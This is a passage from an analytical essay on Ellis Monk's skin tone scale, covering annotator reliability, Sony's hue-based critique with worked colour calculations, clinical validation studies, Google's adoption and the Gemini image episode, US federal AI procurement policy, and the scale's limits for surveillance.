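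The larger experiment used trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five from each country rating every image. Ratings were highly consistent within each country, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. They differed systematically between countries, but the median of all 25 ratings was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The researchers then had annotators rate 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs and found similar consistency.

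These correlations make annotators seem to agree more closely than they do. An intraclass correlation is high when raters' disagreements are small compared with the differences between the people they rate, and those differences are large in a group that covers the whole scale. Matias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.939 among annotators who agreed exactly only 38.8 per cent of the time. Annotators can therefore reliably tell a 3 from a 7, but a single annotator's choice between 5 and 6 means little.

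Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, also found that agreement among annotators changed significantly with the order in which the scale was presented and whether the picture showed a face. A face may lead annotators to guess the person's race and adjust their skin tone rating to fit, which would bring back the confusion of race with skin tone that Monk wants to avoid.

Schumann and colleagues recommend collecting ten ratings for each image, two from each of at least five regions, instead of the usual three in total. They also suggest that a company that knows where people will use its product consider hiring annotators from that region. That advice fits Monk's theory better than the worldwide median does. If skin tone matters because of how people nearby react to it, Indian annotators are the right judges for a study of colorism in India, even where they disagree with Monk.

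### Sony's objection

Later in 2023, Thong, Joniak and Xiang, researchers linked to Sony, argued in *Beyond Skin Tone* that all these annotators were answering too narrow a question, because skin varies from red to yellow as well as from light to dark. As people age, for example, Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower, and white skin darker and redder. A scale of lightness would miss that difference in hue.

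Their software first finds the skin in a photograph and sorts its pixels into five clusters. It drops the two darkest, which are often shadow or facial hair, and averages the rest. It then records two numbers, lightness (L*) and hue. Hue is an angle calculated from the red and yellow components of the colour:

hue = arctan(b* ÷ a*)

Skin with L* above 60 counts as light, and skin with a hue above 55° counts as yellow. By this measure, 66 per cent of the faces in CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, had red skin, as did 82 per cent of those in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces. Only about 6 per cent of the faces in CelebAMask-HQ and about 5 per cent of those in FFHQ had dark, yellow skin.

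Thong and colleagues then looked for products that treated skin hues differently. When shown two faces, Twitter's image-cropping tool selected light skin over dark about 61 per cent of the time, and red skin over yellow about 58 per cent of the time. When they used software to make the skin in photographs redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on people who were not smiling fell from 80.8 to 69.8 per cent.

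The smile result is less certain than the cropping result. The researchers acknowledge that the editing software sometimes altered other things, such as the background or the direction of a person's gaze. If reddening a face also changed its expression slightly, some of the extra errors would not be due to hue. In face recognition tests on only 1,000 pairs of photographs, accuracy differed between hues by about a percentage point or less. The evidence that hue can matter is reasonable, but it doesn't show that hue matters as much as lightness.

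Paresh Dave's Wired article *AI Algorithms Are Biased Against Skin With Yellow Hues* (2023) reported the dispute, though it swaps the figures for the two photograph collections. Monk replied that he had built undertones into his shades. He also doubted that researchers should try to remove human perception from the measurement when the bias they study is social, and said that different measures suit different uses.

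### Testing the reply about undertones

Anyone can check Monk's claim about undertones from the colour codes. Shade 5 is #d7bd96, which on a standard screen is L* 77.9, a* 3.5 and b* 23.1. Its hue is arctan(23.1 ÷ 3.5), or about 81°. On the card that Monk showed the FDA's advisers, shade 8 is #604234, which is L* 31.0, a* 11.0 and b* 13.7, with a hue of about 51°. Google's code for that shade differs by one unit of green, giving a hue of 49°. With either code, shade 8 is much redder than shade 5.

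The same calculation for the whole scale, from the values in Cheng, gives:

| Shade | L* | a* | b* | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 74° |
| 2 | 92.3 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 74° |
| 3 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 89° |
| 4 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88° |
| 5 | 77.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 81° |
| 6 | 55.1 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 74° |
| 7 | 42.5 | 12.3 | 20.5 | 59° |
| 8 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 49° |
| 9 | 21.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 66° |
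| 10 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 67° |

Monk is right that his scale is more than a row of browns from light to dark. But apart from the near-duplicates at the light end, it has only one hue at each level of lightness, which is what Sony objects to.

Suppose two people both have the lightness of shade 5. One matches the shade exactly. The other's skin is just as strongly coloured but has a hue of 50°, which gives a* 15.0 and b* 17.9. The second person's colour is 12.6 units from shade 5, which is more than the distance between shades 4 and 5. Shade 5 is still the nearest match, because shade 4 is 17.5 units away, so both people get the label 5. An engineer who sorted test results by Monk shade would put them in one group, and could not see whether the product worked for one and failed for the other.

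This may affect many people, because all five light shades are yellow by Sony's threshold, while 53 per cent of the faces in FFHQ are light and red. Warm lighting and make-up can redden a face in a photograph, so the true share of people with light, red skin is uncertain. X. Eyeé, who worked on the scale at Google, argued in 2022 that a company cannot know how well a model works for dark-skinned people if its scale leaves most of them out. By the same reasoning, a company that never records hue cannot know whether its product works equally well for redder and yellower skin.

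Later researchers have followed Sony in this. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a colour in three dimensions, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses hue to measure how varied the people in generated images are.

### What a person sees and what software measures

Monk's other reply is stronger for studies of discrimination than for tests of camera software. An employer who discriminates by skin tone reacts to what they see, so researchers studying discrimination need to know how people perceive the applicant, and an exact reading of the skin could be irrelevant. But if a camera's software fails on yellowish skin because of the pixels it receives, measuring those pixels gives more direct evidence.

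Sony's measure and Monk's annotators are also meant to record different things. Thong and colleagues want the colour that appears in the image. In their test, changing the lighting on a face shifted its measured lightness by up to 6 points, while the hue stayed stable. They accept this shift because it is also present in the image that software processes. Schumann and colleagues want annotators to allow for the lighting and judge the person. Matias and colleagues warn that someone with the darkest Monk shade can look like a 3 under strong light. A company testing whether its product works for dark-skinned people has to count that person as dark-skinned, which a trained annotator might do but Sony's software probably would not. The pixel measurement is more useful for finding out why the product failed on a particular picture.

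Software still relies on human judgement. People at Sony chose to drop the two darkest clusters of pixels and to draw the lines at 60 and 55°. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, uses four clusters, keeps the largest until they cover at least 36 per cent of the skin, and then assigns the Monk shade with the nearest CIELAB value. The two methods could give different colours for the same face, and neither choice of clusters is obviously right. The advantage of software is that other researchers can read its rules and reapply them, which they cannot do with an annotator's judgement.

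### Independent tests

In *Raising the standard for skin tone labels* (2026), Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues compared people's skin tone ratings with instrument measurements. Investigators graded 517 adults at Dutch dermatology clinics on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales, and the participants then rated themselves without seeing those grades. A spectrophotometer measured the pigmentation of each person's forearm. Monk ratings followed these measurements more closely than Fitzpatrick ratings did. Participants also agreed more closely with the investigators on the Monk scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, than on the Fitzpatrick scale, with 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

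That is good independent support for Monk's claim that untrained people can use his scale. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because this form of kappa tends to rise with the number of categories, and Monk's scale has four more. Disagreement was also concentrated at the two ends of both scales, and Monk extended his range partly to serve people with skin tones in those ranges.

The instrument also showed how imprecise the shades are. People with the same Monk shade varied almost as much in measured pigmentation as people with the same Fitzpatrick type, with average standard deviations of 11.8° and 13.7° on the individual typology angle, even though ten categories should have been much narrower than six. When Diamantidis and colleagues sorted participants into the three groups in the FDA's draft rules for oximeters, 67.1 per cent of the middle group overlapped with the lightest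 group and 63.0 per cent with the darkest. A manufacturer could fill all three groups correctly by eye and still test a narrower range of pigmentation than the FDA intends, which is a good reason for the draft to require an instrument as well. Diamantidis and colleagues also prefer objective measurement where it is feasible.

An instrument doesn't settle the argument over hue, however, if researchers reduce its reading to the typology angle. Thong and colleagues and Matias and colleagues both criticise the angle's formula for using lightness and b* but leaving out a*, the red component. A spectrophotometer records all three values, so researchers could report hue without taking extra measurements.

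Monk accepts that instruments are useful, and told the FDA's advisers that it is important to collect both subjective and objective measures. Some medical researchers now routinely collect both. MSKCC, a cancer centre in New York, has released skin images from 64 patients, along with Monk and Fitzpatrick ratings, matches to a Pantone colour guide and colorimeter readings, so that others can compare the methods on the same people.

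Instruments can't measure skin tone from the millions of photographs already in data sets, and getting ten human ratings for each would be expensive. Matias and colleagues therefore trained a model to assign Monk shades automatically, using 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. After they gave rarer shades extra weight, the model came within one shade of its training labels about 90 per cent of the time. The human annotators agreed with each other about as closely, coming within one shade 88 per cent of the time. Random guessing would come that close about 28 per cent of the time, and earlier methods often did little better.

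One expert assigned those labels to everyone in the collection, and two others checked a sample of 1,000 people. So the model has learned to grade skin tone roughly as that expert does. If the expert tended to grade some groups a shade too light, the model will probably do the same in every collection it checks, and comparing its grades with the expert's labels would not reveal the error.

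## What Monk expects from corporate fairness work

Monk has mostly asked companies to test their own products. When Google launched his scale in May 2022, he said that companies could remove bias from technology early. Two months later, he told the Harvard Gazette that he hoped other companies would also "take on the work of auditing", whether or not they used his scale.

In such an audit, a company collects photographs of people of every skin shade, has annotators label them, runs its software on them and compares the error rates. If a face detector misses 1 per cent of light-skinned people and 5 per cent of dark-skinned people, engineers can add training photographs or change the exposure and then test again. Auditing early makes sense because a company can update software after launch but can't easily replace the sensor in a tap or phone it has already sold.

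In the Gazette interview, Monk left the auditing to the companies and did not ask them to publish the results. That may be too trusting. The three companies in *Gender Shades* cut their error rates for darker-skinned women after outside researchers had published those rates. The companies had a commercial reason to serve these women before the study, but it had not been enough to make them fix the problem.

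### What Google did with the scale

In its launch post, Google said it was using the scale to test and improve the software that detects faces in images. Alongside the skin tone filter for make-up searches, it added new "Real Tone" filters to Google Photos. Photographers helped to build them, and Google evaluated them with the scale. Google had already introduced Real Tone with the Pixel 6 phone in 2021, as Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022) noted, so Monk's scale does not explain the original improvement to the camera.

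Google said it also planned to use the scale to rank image results and to give publishers a standard way to label pictures with skin tone, hair colour and hair texture. It had not yet built the scale into its ranking, so the varied "cute babies" results that Reuters reported at the launch are weak evidence for the scale. Tulsee Doshi of Google told The Verge that the work on varied results was at a "very early" stage and that the right mix would differ by country, user and query.

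The Verge doubted that Google would follow through. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". Seven years later Google confirmed that it still had not fixed the fault and had disabled the search terms instead.

Wired raised the case of Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, though it called her departure a resignation. It later dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. Gebru says she introduced Google to Monk's work. Her case matters for Monk's proposal because a company that audits itself needs employees who can report bad results without losing their jobs. Doshi told Axios that Google was trying to make it easier for team members to criticise the company.

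2022 is a better date for Google's adoption of the scale than 2020, the year Simon gives. *AAAS Affiliate Professor Ellis Monk Partners with Google* (2022), a notice from Harvard's Department of African and African American Studies (AAAS), dates Google's announcement to 11 May 2022. Simon also writes that Monk launched the scale with Google in the same year that he won his award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the NIH announced in October 2022, according to Harvard AAAS's *AAAS Affiliate Professor Ellis Monk Receives NIH Award* (2022).

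The earlier date probably refers to work inside the company. In its research post, Google said its team had been sharing research on skin tone with other departments for two years and had worked with Monk for one. Until the launch, Google's photo software largely relied on the Fitzpatrick scale.

### The commercial argument

By 2025 many technology companies had retreated from their workplace programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), Monk argued that work on skin tone was better protected because Google wants its products to work for people in India, China and Africa, an aim he called "kind of DEI-immune". He did not think his scale was under threat, since dozens of products at Google and elsewhere already used it. But he expected that funding for future projects could fall "when the political mood shifts" and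 when companies are under pressure to get to market quickly.

The commercial argument is sound as far as it goes. A company gains by fixing a fault if

n × s × m > c

where n is the number of customers the fault affects, s is the share of them who will buy only if the company fixes it, m is the profit on each customer and c is the cost of the fix. Suppose the fix costs $1 million, the profit is $20 and 5 per cent of affected customers would otherwise go elsewhere. The company then needs more than a million affected customers. A phone maker with buyers on every continent has them. A company with 200,000 customers, a tenth of them affected, would earn $20,000 from the same fix.

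Monk told the Associated Press that consumers had "a huge positive response" to Google's changes, but the article has no sales or survey figures to support this. Without them, it is hard to say how large the consumer response to such changes is, even for Google.

Testing also costs money before a company knows whether it has a fault to fix. Suppose a face detector misses 2 per cent of people of one shade and 4 per cent of another. A company needs photographs of about 1,140 people of each shade to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten shades would require 11,400 photographs, and 114,000 ratings if the company follows Schumann and colleagues' advice to collect ten per image. Google can easily afford this, but a start-up might test three broad groups instead, or none. Medical devices cost far more to test, because volunteers have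 to come to a laboratory and give blood.

The argument also assumes that customers notice the fault. People can see when a camera makes them look wrong, and they can buy a different one. A patient whose oximeter reads too high sees a healthy number, and in a hospital someone else chose the device. Manufacturers may therefore lose few sales because of this fault, which is a good reason for the FDA to set limits on it.

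Market pressure is weakest when the people a system fails are not its customers. Pedestrians and criminal suspects can't take their business elsewhere, because they didn't choose the driver's car or the police force's face recognition software. A carmaker still has some reason to test, since it has to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity.

Google's response to the "gorillas" label shows that even a company with customers all over the world may choose an easy workaround. Google may reasonably have thought that even a very rare repeat of the insult would be unacceptable. Disabling the search terms prevented one but left the software's underlying weakness in place.

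### Whether the scale is infrastructure

Monk went further in Simon's article than he had the year before, saying that the scale "has really become infrastructure for fairness". The Harvard Department of Sociology announced the article on 26 May 2026 in *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026).

This is most convincing for medical devices. Simon reports that since 2024, two recommendations from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), on biometric devices and pulse oximeters, have named the scale, and that manufacturers such as Medtronic have begun to use it. Such a standard can outlast a change of managers or political mood because companies that want to meet it have to keep testing.

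Consumer products have less protection. A company has to repeat its fairness tests for each new model, because each may fail in new ways. Google Research describes the scale as part of Search, Photos and other products, but the scale could remain part of a make-up filter even if Google had stopped testing its new models by skin tone. It is unclear how much of that testing Google still did in December 2026. Monk may be right that the scale is safe, but the work that makes it useful could still shrink.

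### Gemini's image generator

One of Google's own products contributed a lot to the political mood that Monk described. According to the Associated Press, Google's research had found that when users asked its image software for people in various professions, it favoured lighter-skinned faces and men, and when it showed women, it favoured younger ones. Google tried to correct this before it released the image generator in its Gemini chatbot in early 2024, but it overcorrected. When asked for America's founding fathers, Gemini produced men in eighteenth-century dress who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and temporarily withdrew the feature.

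A Monk-scale audit would not have caught this mistake, because those pictures had the wide range of skin tones that such an audit checks for. The right mix depends on the request, and a request for historical figures calls for a different mix than a request for surgeons.

It is not clear that Monk's scale contributed to the failure. Tech Brew (2023) interviewed Dominique Mungin, a Google manager who had worked on the scale and on Real Tone, as the company moved further into image generation. The interview shows that staff and concerns overlapped, but not that Google used the scale to set Gemini's correction.

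Conservatives treated the episode as proof that Google had put politics into its products. Fortune (2025) described liberal bias in chatbots as a long-standing rallying point for Donald Trump's loudest supporters in the technology industry, including David Sacks, who became his top AI adviser. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Google's software had tried "to tell us that George Washington was Black".

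### Federal policy since 2025

In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee sent subpoenas to Google and 14 other technology companies. According to the Associated Press, the committee's targets included past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. Jim Jordan, the committee's chair, said he wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed the companies to censor lawful speech. The Commerce Department's standards agency removed "AI fairness" from an appeal to outside researchers and told them to work on "reducing ideological bias" instead. In July the White House announced plans to remove references to diversity from federal AI safety guidelines (Michigan Public, 2025).

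Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, told the Associated Press that anyone who worries about ideological bias has accepted that algorithms can be biased, as researchers like her had been saying for years. Both sides do object to skewed outputs, but people can agree much more easily that a camera has missed a face than on what a neutral answer to a political question would be. Companies can defend skin tone tests for cameras as ordinary accuracy work, but when they adjust who appears in generated pictures, they have to defend a choice about representation.

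The rules that followed allow this defence. Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers large language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its requirement that these models not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This wording does not stop a company from checking whether a camera works on dark skin. A hidden instruction to diversify every picture, like the one people suspected in Gemini, would be harder to defend than a make-up filter that users set themselves.

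In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Vought told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated its ban on ideological dogmas but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested a model, and may ask for the results of bias tests. They should make the same requests for image generators where feasible. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Axios judged in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that the instructions read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than the order had.

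By autumn 2026 federal buyers were taking different approaches. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the "unbiased AI" wording from its new contract clause. The GSA kept the right to test language models for bias, and sellers must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. On 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that the White House rules were mandatory and gave them contract wording to enforce the rules.

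None of this forbids the audits Monk wants. The larger risk is that companies will avoid anything that looks like DEI, whether or not a rule covers it. In Value the Markets' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, the civil rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer predicted that the order would have "massive influence" because technology companies were already giving in to the administration. Google had not commented on the order by then. That doesn't show it had cut any work on skin tone, but a company that audits quietly is also less likely to publish the results.

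### The end of Monk's grant

The clearest loss of funding in Monk's own case involved public money. He planned to use a five-year NIH award for a national survey that would follow the same African Americans over time, and for work with optics experts on pulse oximeters. Simon reports that the grant was "terminated in 2025". NIH's *The Optics of Health* (2022) lists a project period of 1 September 2022 to 14 March 2025, about half of the planned five years. Associated Press photo captions date Monk's interview about falling funding to 26 February 2025, just over two weeks before that end date.

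The NIH record gives no reason for the termination. Politics is a plausible explanation. The NIH ended more than 2,000 grants between January and May 2025, many of them on health disparities, according to UC San Diego's *NIH grant terminations disproportionately impact minority scientists*. But it cancelled about 600 grants in actions against whole institutions over alleged antisemitism on campus, so a grant's subject was not always the reason.

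The loss matters for Monk's hopes about companies, because they are least likely to fund research that might embarrass them. An oximeter manufacturer has little reason to pay for a study that its device might fail while a competitor's passes. Simon credits the NIH money with prompting Monk's work on oximeters, which led to the study of 34 devices. Monk told Simon that he intends to continue the work and sees a use for it in other tests that take readings through the skin, such as electrocardiograms.

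### Monk's ties to Google

A reader could fairly object that Monk is not an independent judge of Google. Axios reported that Google licensed the scale from him before releasing it for anyone to use. His website lists a visiting post at Google and a Google email address. He and Google employees also wrote the main studies supporting the scale together. When he says that customers loved the changes, or that Google wants to serve everybody, he is praising a company he works with and its use of his own invention.

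Monk's slides for *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories*, an undated talk that presents the scale, include a disclosure page that reads "None". Events differ in what they ask speakers to disclose, so this is not evidence that he concealed anything. His Google post is on his own website.

These ties are a reason to discount Monk's praise of companies, but not everything he says about them. His prediction that funding could fall was unflattering to the industry, and someone interested only in promoting his scale would not have invited companies to audit without it. Researchers can also check the scale without him, as Diamantidis and colleagues did in the Netherlands, though they can't check Google's internal tests unless Google publishes them. Monk does not appear to have replied publicly to the objection.

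### Better face recognition and surveillance

Monk wants products to work equally well on all skin. In face recognition, that could spare some innocent people, since police in several American cities have wrongly arrested Black men after false matches. But greater accuracy could also make the police more willing to use the technology. If 2 per cent of 1,000 searches produce a false match, 20 people come under false suspicion. If a better system halves the error rate but the police run 3,000 searches, the number rises to 30.

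Correct matches can do harm as well. A government that wants to identify people at a protest, or to keep watch on a minority, needs software that recognises their faces. If those people have dark skin, a system that fails on dark skin may be safer for them than one that works.

Some companies have responded by restricting sales. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop supplying face recognition to the police, amid concern about mass surveillance and racial profiling. Better accuracy on dark skin would not have addressed that concern. Radical AI later interviewed Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, in *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*.

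The objection is much weaker against the rest of Monk's programme, since nobody is safer when, for example, an oximeter misreads their blood oxygen. Google's stated use of the scale was face detection, which finds whether a picture contains a face but doesn't identify the person, though a recognition system has to detect a face before it can identify anyone. Skin tone labels carry a separate risk, because software that can sort photographs by skin tone for a fairness test can also search security footage for dark-skinned people.

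Monk does not seem to have addressed surveillance in his public statements about the scale. His call for audits is compatible with a ban on police face recognition, but such audits can only show whether a system works equally well across skin tones. A company or a legislature would still have to decide whether the police should have it.
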